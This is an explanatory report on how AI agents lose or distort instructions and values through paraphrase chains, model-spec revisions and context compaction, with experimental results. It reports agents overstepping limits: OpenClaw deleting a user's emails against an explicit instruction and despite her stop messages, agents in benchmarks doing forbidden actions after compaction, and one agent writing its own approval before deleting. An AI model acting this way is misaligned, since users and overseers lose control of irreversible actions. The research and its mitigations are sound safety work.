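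Ten nearly identical responses make it very unlikely that Claude was inventing the text each time, but they don't show that the text matches the original. If Claude had memorized a sentence incorrectly during training, it could have repeated the same mistake in all ten.

The recovered document can be compared with the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Two Anthropic employees who shared *Claude's new constitution* on LessWrong noted that the constitution contained almost all of the recovered document's content but was more than twice as long. The recovered text was therefore close in substance to a real Anthropic document. Its word-for-word accuracy is harder to judge, because the published text is a later, expanded version and Anthropic may have changed some of the wording itself.

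Repetition is the most likely reason for such good recall. In their prompt for generating documents, Kutasov and colleagues asked for direct quotations from the constitution where they fit, and Anthropic applied their methods to released models from Opus 4.5 onwards. A model trained on thousands of documents that quote the same passages would have many chances to memorise them. Hintze's student model likewise memorised a program that its training text repeated.

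The episode shows that a model can reproduce text it was trained on with few changes in wording. It is much weaker evidence that the model adopted the values in that text, since an agent could perfectly recite a line about asking before deletion and still delete a folder without asking.

### Separating edits, training errors and new situations

A new model may behave differently from the old one because the developer changed the document. This is easy to check by comparing published versions. The document used to train Claude grew from about 14,000 tokens in the version Weiss recovered to more than 35,000 in January, a far larger change than the loss of one parenthetical remark.

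OpenAI's October revision also retired most of the company's detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that the cuts included whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, and objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. If a later GPT model is less warm, training may have faithfully transmitted a document that calls for less warmth.

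The revision also moved the guidance on side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. An agent might therefore stop asking before it deletes files because a user told it to stop, as the new Spec allows. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do.

Other differences arise because training fails to instil what the document describes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. Some lag is expected because OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. It treats accidental teaching as a serious bug and changes either the model's behaviour or the Spec. If it changes the Spec to match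 the behaviour, the next generation is intentionally trained to have a value that began as a copying error.

OpenAI tracks such gaps by testing its models on a small number of examples for as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Newer models comply more often. OpenAI considers most of this improvement real but attributes a small part to testing older models against more recent policies. An older model may follow the Spec of its time well and still score badly against a later version. A fair measure of copying error therefore compares each model with the text its developers were using when they trained it.

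A model can also match the document in every situation its training covered and depart from it in a new one. OpenAI notes that no training can cover all possible uses, and that a model may give the right responses in training for unintended reasons. For example, an agent might learn to ask for confirmation only when a command contains the word "delete". It would pass every test that used that word but overwrite a folder without asking.

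Better examples can reduce this risk, but only if they distinguish the intended rule from the alternatives. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec because several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show what to do in hard cases. A model trained on such examples could still learn the wrong rule.

A developer could measure the effect of an edit by training the same base model several times on the old document and several times on the new one. Models trained on the same version would differ only because of variation in training, so a consistent difference between the two groups could be attributed to the edit. Testing both groups on familiar and unfamiliar tasks would show whether the models had failed to learn a rule or had learned one that worked only in familiar cases.

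## Chains of paraphrase between language models

Agents that rewrite text for each other often can't check the original. An agent that sees only the latest version can't tell which phrases the original author chose and which another model added. The models' weights stay the same, so all the change is in the text.

### Measuring change along a chain

Bartlett introduced the transmission chain in 1932. One person reads a text and retells it, the next person receives only the retelling, and so on. Kempe's handaxe study used the same design with pictures. With language models, a program sends a model an instruction and a text, then sends the reply with the same instruction to a fresh copy of the model. Researchers can run many chains from one starting text to separate changes that recur in every chain from accidents in a single one.

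Researchers can compare each version with the one just before it (change per step) or with the original (cumulative change), and the two measures can give different results. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Mohamed and colleagues asked models to rephrase the sentence "We begin with a prologue", with the models always picking the most probable token. Qwen2.5-7B changed "begin" to "start", then back to "begin", and kept alternating. Every step changed a word, yet no version was more than one word away from the original. A chain can also change very little per step and still end up far from the original. If each rewrite loses 1% of a text's content and nothing lost comes back, 39% is gone after 50 rewrites.

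### Estimating an attractor

An attractor is a state towards which successive versions move from many different starting points. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors in 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. They used six models, 20 human-written starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran each combination five times.

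They measured four properties of every version, none of which is a value. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity is scored from −1 to 1. Difficulty is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of hard words. Length is the number of characters.

For each model, instruction and property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 steps from the value at the start:

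final value = I + s × initial value

The attractor's position is I ÷ (1 − s), the one value the line leaves unchanged. Its strength is 1 − s. If s is 1, differences between the starting texts survive in full. If s is 0, every chain is expected to end in the same place.

Suppose that for difficulty, I is 9 and s is 0.25. The position is then 12 and the strength 0.75. A text that starts at 20 should end at 14, and one that starts at 8 should end at 11. Another 50 steps would bring them to 12.5 and 11.75. A pull of only about 2.7% of the remaining distance at each step is enough to produce a strength of 0.75, and a test of one rewrite could easily miss a pull that small.

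Every combination had an attractor by this definition, but the definition only requires a slope below 1, and noisy measurements of the starting texts can flatten a slope without any attraction. The method also assumes a single attractor. With the two Llama models, positivity ended up in two separate clusters, so the estimated position could fall between them, where there were few texts. As a check, Perez and colleagues estimated the positions from the first 10 steps alone and judged by eye that they matched the texts after 50 steps fairly well.

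### Looser instructions strengthen the pull

Attraction was weakest when models had to rephrase a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. In further experiments that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed, looser instructions again produced stronger attraction. This is probably because a loose instruction leaves more for the model to fill in, and a model tends to fill gaps the same way each time. In one Llama model, raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, also strengthened attraction in the rephrasing and inspiration tasks.

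Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to almost zero. The spread of positivity stayed close to the original when the instruction was to rephrase. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them.

Results after the first step often predicted later results poorly. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic after nine. A developer who tested only one rewrite would have ranked the two models incorrectly for the longer chain.

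These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the particular positions and strengths are now out of date. The effect of the instruction seems more durable, and other work is consistent with this. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that chains of translation distort information, and that restrictive prompts and temperature control reduce the distortion. Agents in ordinary use may not be told to pass a message on as accurately as possible, and *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that such an instruction may artificially raise the fidelity that an experiment measures.

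### Standstill, bursts and cycles

An attractor describes where chains end up on average, but a single chain can take an uneven path. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with one chain of 50 agents, in which each agent made a new story from the previous one. Long stretches without change alternated with bursts of revision, so anyone who saw only an unchanging stretch would have concluded that copying was exact. From generation 14 to 41, the stories stayed in one region of meaning, which may have been an attractor. The word "magic" lasted almost throughout, while "learn" disappeared after the first few generations. This was one preliminary run with an older model, so it mainly shows that a stretch without change can end.

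Geng and colleagues ran much longer chains with GPT-4o-mini, 450 in all, each with 500 rephrasings. Each chain began with the opening sentence of a book chapter, film script or news story, and the model picked its words partly at random. On average, a chain produced between 104 and 163 different sentences, depending on the type of text, so most steps repeated an earlier sentence. But about two-thirds to three-quarters of the chains still produced at least one new sentence in their last 50 steps, and only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer by then.

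Chains in which the model always picks the most probable token usually settle into a fixed sentence or a short loop within a few steps. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites similar findings that repeated paraphrasing often ends in a loop of two versions. A stable loop need not include the original sentence. Llama-3.1-8B turned "We begin with a prologue" into "The story commences with a prologue" and then alternated between that and "The narrative begins with a prologue". The first step removed the word "we", which never came back, although nothing in the process was random.

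### Recent chains that pass on facts and rules

A strong recent model can relay facts with very little loss when that is its only task. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave models briefs that each contained twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task and by when, and had them restate the whole brief six times in succession. A strong commercial model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested, from free prose to structured data. When also told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim, it kept all of them. A small model with 1.5 billion weights kept only 61% to 82%. This kind of fidelity therefore depends heavily on capability, and the older chains probably overstate how much a current model would lose when it tries to copy.

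However, agents usually do more than restate. They summarise a review, fit it into a plan or adapt it for another role. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how such handoffs affect a rule that forbids an action until somebody has met a condition. In one of their examples, an agent may not send a summary outside the company until a security review approves it. The next agent still mentions the missing approval in its handoff but calls it a formality, and the last agent asks to send the summary.

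In every trial, the first agent had correctly recognised the rule. When the handoff included the rule in full, the rule always kept its force. When the handoff went through several simulated rounds of compression, the rule lost its force 97% of the time, and the last agent chose a forbidden action 32% of the time. When the handoff left the matter for someone else to resolve, the rule lost its force less often (77%), but the last agent chose a forbidden action more often (61%).

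Adding one label that told the agent to stop cut forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while adding only a description of the missing approval left them at 73%. A similarity score would therefore be a weak test of whether a rule has been preserved, because a paraphrase can keep the topic but drop the obligation. Testing behaviour alone can miss rules that have been weakened. Light summaries weakened a quarter of the rules without causing any forbidden actions, and a later rewrite of those summaries would have started from the weaker version.

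The percentages depend on the set-up. Sun and colleagues told the last agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and to let mere caveats pass, and they simulated all the rounds of compression in a single model response. The rules also governed workflows, not values, though a value could lose its force in the same way as a deletion rule. Real chains may lose more as they get longer, since *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found most of the loss in summaries of summaries.

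### Thirty rewrites of an expert's instructions

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, documents in which experts explain how to do a task. Each model identified problems in a document and tried to improve it, thirty times in a row, without testing it. The same model then attempted the task using the revised document. On a benchmark of 87 tasks, the average success rate fell from 40.2% with the original documents to 25.7% with the thirtieth version.

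The researchers had each model write ten documents from a one-sentence description of the topic, to see what it would write without the expert's document. They split the expert's document into items, such as steps and warnings, and counted how many of the ten documents contained each one. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items found in all ten documents survived, compared with only 23.1% of the items found in none, which only the expert had supplied.

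Guo and colleagues repeated the test with two written policies for customer service agents, one for an airline and one for a shop. These policies are closer to norms than the task instructions are, because they set rules for what an agent may do. The table shows the share of 164 tasks that each model completed successfully.

| Policy the agent worked from | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
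| Original | 64.0% | 72.6% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| Rewritten, with lost items restored that the model never wrote unaided | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Rewritten, with the other lost items restored | 23.2% | 19.5% |

GPT-6.1-Sol did worst with its rewritten policies even though it had kept 66% of the items it would not have written unaided, compared with 45% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Losing a few rules can evidently cause most of the drop in performance. There were only two policies, and results varied widely between chains, with GPT-5.6-Luna keeping from 9% to 51% of such items across ten chains.

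These losses show what happens when a capable model revises a text in good faith and nobody checks the result against the original. Agents that maintain their own instruction files may work in much the same way. The losses don't measure how well the models could have copied the document, because the instruction to improve it invited changes.

### Stability without faithful copying

The chains bear on a long dispute about how human traditions can last for centuries even though people retell them loosely. The Baku, a dream-eating creature made of parts of several animals, has been part of Japanese folklore since at least the 15th century. One school of cultural evolution explains such stability mainly by selection among variants and by how people learn from each other. Proponents of the other school, cultural attraction theory, object that traditions can be stable without faithful copying.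 If everyone who hears a garbled story repairs it in a similar way, the errors don't build up and the story stays recognisable.

If this is right, developers may not need exact copying to keep an AI system's values stable, because similar models might all rebuild the same value from an imperfect description.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, offers some evidence that values can survive paraphrase. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts. In some runs they could choose any aim, and in others they had to make themselves happier or better. One GPT-4o run continued for 101 versions. About 30% of the distinct words in each of GPT-4o's self-improvement prompts were new, so hardly any of the original wording could have lasted to the final version. Yet the prompts continued to express honesty, clarity and curiosity, and these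 three values appeared in most runs of every model.

However, every run began with an empty prompt, so there was no outside value to preserve. When Stroganov asked five of the models directly about their values, each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's. In rewriting the prompts, the models seem to have returned to values they already had. That stability was partial, because 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four core groups of value words along the way. Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior.

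Faithful copying would preserve content that the receivers would not produce by themselves, while reconstruction would replace it with something more familiar. The gap between 84.2% and 23.1% in the expert documents fits reconstruction. Guo and colleagues also ran some of the chains three times, and the versions ended at almost the same distance from what the model would have written alone. This suggests that the end state was fairly predictable, even though it differed from the expert's document.

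Mixing models would probably not solve the problem, because they would tend to lose the same things. If one model never wrote an item unaided, there was an 82% chance that another model didn't either, compared with the 48% expected if the gaps were unrelated.

The objection is correct about stability, but it doesn't establish that the stable value is the original one. A common value such as honesty may survive many paraphrases because most models would write it anyway. An unusual value, or an unusually strict version of a common one, lacks this support. For example, a chain that began with "ask before deleting anything" could drift to "confirm before deleting important files", which most models might readily write, and stay there for a very long time. None of these experiments started a chain from an unusual moral position, so how quickly one would fade is unknown.

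### An example with attraction and random error

A small model can separate the two kinds of copying error. Let x be the percentage of deletions for which an instruction requires permission, and let A be the percentage that the models would choose themselves. Each rewrite closes a share a of the gap between x and A and adds a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ:

next x = x + a × (A − x) + random error

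If x starts at x₀, its average after t rewrites is:

A + (1 − a)ᵗ × (x₀ − A)

Suppose the instruction starts at 80% and the models favour 30%. The table gives the average over many chains, with the standard deviation between chains in brackets.

| Attraction (a) | Random error (σ) | After 10 rewrites | After 50 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 point | 47% (2.2) | 30% (2.3) |
| 0.1 | None | 47% (0) | 30% (0) |
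| 0 | 1 point | 80% (3.2) | 80% (7.1) |
| 0 | None | 80% (0) | 80% (0) |

With attraction, the chains stay close together and have almost stopped moving after 50 rewrites. The later versions, seen alone, would look very stable, although they have lost 50 of the original 80 points. Without attraction, the average remains correct, but individual chains wander further and further from it. Agreement between chains is therefore poor evidence that they have kept the original.

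The attraction persists without random error. The Llama chain that lost the word "we" had no randomness, much like the second row of the table. In this example, every chain reaches 30% in the same way when randomness is switched off.

Both terms must be zero for every chain to keep its starting point. In that case, a chain that starts at 80% stays at 80%, and one that starts at 5% because somebody mistyped the rule stays at 5%. Attraction would have moved the second chain up to 30%, closer to what the rule's author meant.

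In Zeng's relays, an inserted mistake usually persisted even though copying was far from perfect. Partway through some of the small model's chains, Zeng replaced the name of the person responsible for a task with a wrong one. Three rewrites later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of those chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message indicated the right name, so the later agents had no way to correct it.

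## Instructions lost when an agent summarises its own history

Even a single agent can lose an instruction when compaction replaces its history with a summary. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described what seemed to be such a case. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent with access to her email, to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. In the posts that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue writes that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that controlled it.

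Yue says the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, and that Yue admitted to a "rookie mistake".

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this diagnosis to Yue herself. It is plausible but may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue saying she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and might have missed one. Losing an old message also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue's messages telling it to stop, which were only minutes old.

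Yue's instruction concerned one task, and the experiments below test users' instructions and company rules, not values. But if an agent's only copy of a value is a line of text in its context, compaction can remove it in the same way.

### How compaction works

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, which is its context window. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the software around the model does the following:

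1. It compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold, usually 90% to 95% of the window.
2. It sends a model the history and asks for a summary. This is usually the same model that is doing the work.
3. It removes the older history and puts the summary in its place. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, OpenClaw keeps the most recent messages intact.
4. The agent continues from the summary.

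Agents also summarise their history because a model's responses get worse as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. Each such summary, or compaction, is one generation of copying.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that summarising shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. Summaries of longer histories were hardly any longer. One model wrote 672 tokens about agent histories of 10,000 tokens and 857 tokens about histories ten times as long. When a one-line rule sits in a long history, the summariser therefore has to fit it and far more other material into about the same space. With the best open-weight summariser, about 90% of instructions survived in the shorter histories and 36% in the longer ones.

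The wording of the summary prompt also affects how many instructions the model keeps. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks for anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state and next steps, but doesn't mention the user's restrictions. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence asking for every lasting instruction, retention in chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, so asking for them evidently doesn't guarantee that the model keeps them.

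### A reconstruction of the inbox incident

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce what Yue described. They built an inbox of 460 emails, most of them from the energy company Enron, and asked an agent to suggest deletions but not act until told. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and OpenClaw's compaction prompt. The inbox was about 157,000 tokens long, and compaction happened at 100,000. The researchers then continued each of 20 compacted histories five times, using neutral phrases such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion.

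The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). Each summary was used in five sessions, so the sessions are not fully independent, and the instruction probably survived in only five of the 20 summaries.

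This makes Yue's explanation more credible, although it can't confirm what happened in her inbox. A lost instruction also doesn't always lead to a violation. In most of the sessions where the instruction was lost, the agent still only suggested deletions, perhaps because the summary still described the task as making suggestions.

### Violations when the rule leaves the summary

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested a wider range of rules with ConstraintRot, a benchmark published in June. Each trial begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent works on ordinary tasks until the history is long enough to compact, then receives a request that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's last action for the forbidden effect, so counting violations requires no judgement. Chen ran 1,323 trials with seven models and nine rules.

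With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After the agent summarised its history once (one compaction), models broke the rule in 30% of trials, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never received the rule did what it forbade in 47% of trials, so on average one compaction removed almost two thirds of the rule's effect.

For five of the models, an AI judge then checked whether the summaries still contained the rule. The models broke the rule in none of the 90 trials where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Some of these trials included extra text designed to push the rule out. Three judges rechecked 81 compacted trials and found nearly the same rates, 0% and 40%.

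Chen also edited the summaries directly, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and 0% of the time when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

A tighter word limit made the losses worse. When Chen cut the summary budget from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. These violation rates are fairly consistent with agents breaking 38% of the rules that a summary drops, which would produce violations in about 5% of trials at 300 words and 29% at 15.

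GLM-5.1's good record depended on its own summaries. In a test with five company rules, it broke the rule in 7% of trials when it continued from its own summary, but in 53% when it continued from one by DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule in 93% of trials with its own summaries and in 13% with GLM-5.1's. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the differences are large. A model that follows instructions well can therefore misbehave if a different model, or an older version of the same one, writes its summaries.

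### Rules in the context and norms in the weights

Five of Chen's rules were company policies that a model has no reason to follow unless told to. The other four were safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models often follow because of their training. The table shows how much compaction raised the violation rate for each, based on 21 trials per rule.

| Rule | Kind | Rise in violations |
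|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Company policy | 67 points |
| Email nobody outside the company | Company policy | 62 points |
| Don't send status reports by email | Company policy | 43 points |
| Spend no more than $100 | Company policy | 43 points |
| Change databases only in the approved region | Company policy | 33 points |
| Don't delete data from a live database | Safety norm | 14 points |
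| Don't read a secret login key | Safety norm | 10 points |
| Don't disclose a social security number | Safety norm | 0 points |
| Don't switch off audit logging | Safety norm | 0 points |

After compaction, the violation rate rose by an average of 50 percentage points for company policies and 6 for safety norms, though the second figure comes from just five violations in 84 trials. This is close to a comparison between values carried in text and values carried in weights. The smaller rise for safety norms is expected, because compaction changes only the text, so refusals trained into the weights remain.

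However, the two sets of rules also differ in how obviously risky the requests that break them sound. A request to delete live data sounds dangerous even to someone who has never heard the rule, whereas a request to email a contract to an outside lawyer sounds like normal work. The model could therefore recognise the danger from the request alone in only one set of trials. The agent also had some version of the safety norms in its weights, in addition to the text it received. The experiment shows that the weights are a useful backup, but it doesn't show how text and weights would compare for the same rule.

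A fairer test would train one arbitrary policy, such as the spending limit, into one copy of a model and state it in the context of another. Both copies would then go through the same compactions and receive the same request. Training might instil the policy imperfectly, as it does with written statements of values, but compaction should not degrade it further in the trained copy.

The rule "ask before deleting anything" probably falls between Chen's two groups. A model may have learned some caution about deletion in training, and it would keep that caution after a compaction. But the stricter requirement to ask every time may exist only in the text. An agent that lost the text would then return to its usual level of caution, much as chains of paraphrase between separate models drift towards what those models would have written anyway.

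### Which instructions survive

Besides the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues built CONPACT, a test suite published in August 2026 that measures how often summaries keep users' instructions. They wrote 15 instructions, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder", and inserted each into 50 long histories of chats, tool use or online research. Their main tests used histories of 100,000 tokens with the instruction in the first user message.

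On average, only 17% of the instructions survived across 24 combinations of method and kind of history. Results ranged from 0% to 98%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent. Two of the eight methods don't summarise. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes less informative words, and both lost almost all the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt kept 98% of instructions in research histories and 88% in tool-use histories, but only 7% in chats. The researchers had joined about 128 short conversations to make each chat history, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date, even though its wording covered the whole session.

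An instruction's position made a large difference to whether it was kept. In tool-use histories, the best open-weight summariser kept 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Calling an instruction important raised retention from 24% to 38% for the same summariser. Repeating an instruction also helped, but repetitions beyond about 30 added little.

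Instructions that users gave in real work seem to survive more often, at least with some agents. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 coding sessions between people and agents and identified 269 instructions that still applied at the time of a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them according to an AI judge, and about 75% according to a second judge.

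Summaries dropped only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review, and 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch. A rule to ask before deleting is the kind of instruction that summaries dropped most often. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a rule about deletion, but it can't do the task correctly.

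The gap with CONPACT's 17% arises partly because the researchers counted different things. Many of the 269 instructions described the product, and any useful summary would include those. The real sessions also used different models and software. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 restrictions taken from real software requests, and no summariser kept more than 29% of them, so real wording alone does not explain the gap.

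### Good task scores without the rules

Compaction often does little harm to an agent's task performance. Salle and colleagues gave agents long tasks, such as reproducing machine-learning papers and rebuilding programs from scratch, and varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the paper task at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more.

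This is probably because these agents save their work as files. If a summary leaves out how a function works, the agent can open the file and check. A rule in the user's first message usually isn't saved in a file. In the program-building task, that message banned copying the original program, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. The first summary dropped about one of these three rules on average, although the agent was explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist, and the task score did not reflect the loss.

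Salle and colleagues also checked whether agents broke rules that their summaries had dropped. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary kept (19%). In the program-building task, they broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases and a kept rule in 0.3%. Both differences could be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs with violations, the agent broke a rule before any compaction.

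These results are compatible with Chen's much larger effect. Every ConstraintRot trial ends with a request for the forbidden action, so ConstraintRot measures what happens when somebody tests a lost rule. That may happen rarely in ordinary work, and half of the dropped instructions in the real sessions never became relevant again. A rule against deleting emails could be missing for days without consequences, until the agent next works on an inbox. The study of real sessions could also easily have missed a real effect, because it had only 24 relevant cases.

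### Several summaries in a row

Long tasks can require many compactions, each working from the previous summary. If each compaction independently keeps a rule with probability r, the rule survives n compactions with probability rⁿ. The same formula describes the survival of a trait with one cultural parent. The table applies it to three measured rates.

| Measured retention in one compaction | After 5 compactions | After 10 | Compactions until half are lost |
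|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (Chen, 300-word summaries) | 53% | 28% | 5.4 |
| 81% (all instructions in real coding sessions) | 35% | 12% | 3.3 |
| 64% (instructions about how to work) | 11% | 1% | 1.6 |

Repeated compaction increases violations. In Chen's benchmark, the violation rate rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four compactions. But the formula assumes that losses are independent, and measurements from the program-building task suggest they aren't. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules on average, so 69% remained. At that rate, the formula predicts that less than 3% of the rules would remain after ten compactions and practically none after thirty. The tenth summary lacked 1.93 rules, so 36% remained, and the thirtieth lacked 2.65, so 12% remained.

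One reason is that survival rates vary widely between rules and between models. Suppose half of all rules have a 99% chance of surviving each compaction and the other half have a 40% chance. If every rule had the average chance of 69.5%, 2.6% would remain after ten compactions. With the split, about 90% of the first half survives, so about 45% of all the rules remain. The models in the study differed by a similar amount. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked an average of 0.51 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex's lacked 2.73. A rule that has reached one summary may also be under a heading that the next summary copies, which would make it less likely to be lost later.

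Wang and colleagues also noticed that agents sometimes restated a restriction while working, so a rule missing from one summary could return in a later one. Other dependencies between summaries could speed up the loss. For example, an agent that changes "never delete" to "avoid deleting" in one summary may leave the rule out of the next because the weaker version seems too minor to mention.

The pooled average from the program-building task also overstates how quickly any single run loses the rules. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its history about 28 times per run across all tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the figures for later compactions come mainly from models that lost most of the rules at the start. To predict what will happen to a given rule, a developer would have to follow it through many compactions by the model that will do the work.

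### Putting the exact words back

If rewriting causes the loss, software can avoid it by copying the rule verbatim into the new context instead of summarising it. Chen calls this constraint pinning. It reduced violations after compaction to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. Agents with the pinned rule completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary, uncompacted history, so pinning did not make them too cautious.

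Chen also placed the same rule in different parts of the context. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory. It did not raise them when the rule was in the system message, which the software carries over unchanged. The rule was text in every case, so the difference must come from how the software handles that text.

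Wang and colleagues separated the effect of rewriting from that of a long history. They let gpt-oss-120b respond freely to requests that tested six of their instructions. The table leaves out responses too unclear to judge.

| What the model received | Responses that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| The full history, without the instruction | 28% |
| The full history, with the instruction near the start | 73% |
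| A summary of that history | 32% |
| A summary, with the instruction added after it | 99.7% |

Summarising removed nearly all of the instruction's effect, and adding the exact words back more than restored it. The wording was intact both times, so copying error doesn't explain the gap between 73% and 99.7%. The model probably gave less weight to the instruction when it was near the start of 100,000 tokens than when it came just before the request. Software that copies an instruction verbatim therefore also has to place it where the model will take account of it.

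Even repeating the instruction after compaction may not be enough. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues used the first message after compaction to repeat the instruction to wait. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. In one of the 13, it wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email.

A person or program also has to decide which sentences to protect. Wang and colleagues used a small language model that reads each user message, rewrites any lasting instruction as one sentence and adds it to a list. The software attaches this list to every new summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions, depending on the kind of history, and agents then complied 93% to 96% of the time in multiple-choice tests. This method rewrites each instruction only once. If it captures 93% of instructions and the software copies the list exactly,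 93% will remain after ten compactions, whereas repeated summaries that each kept 81% would leave about 12%.

Yue's agent ended up with a similar safeguard. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent promised afterwards to make her request a permanent rule and wrote it into MEMORY.md, a file whose contents effectively survive compaction. But a permanent rule can outlast its purpose. If Yue later approved a batch of deletions in the chat, the next compaction could drop the approval and keep the rule. The list that Wang and colleagues describe has a similar weakness, because the procedure adds new instructions but has no step for removing those a user withdraws.
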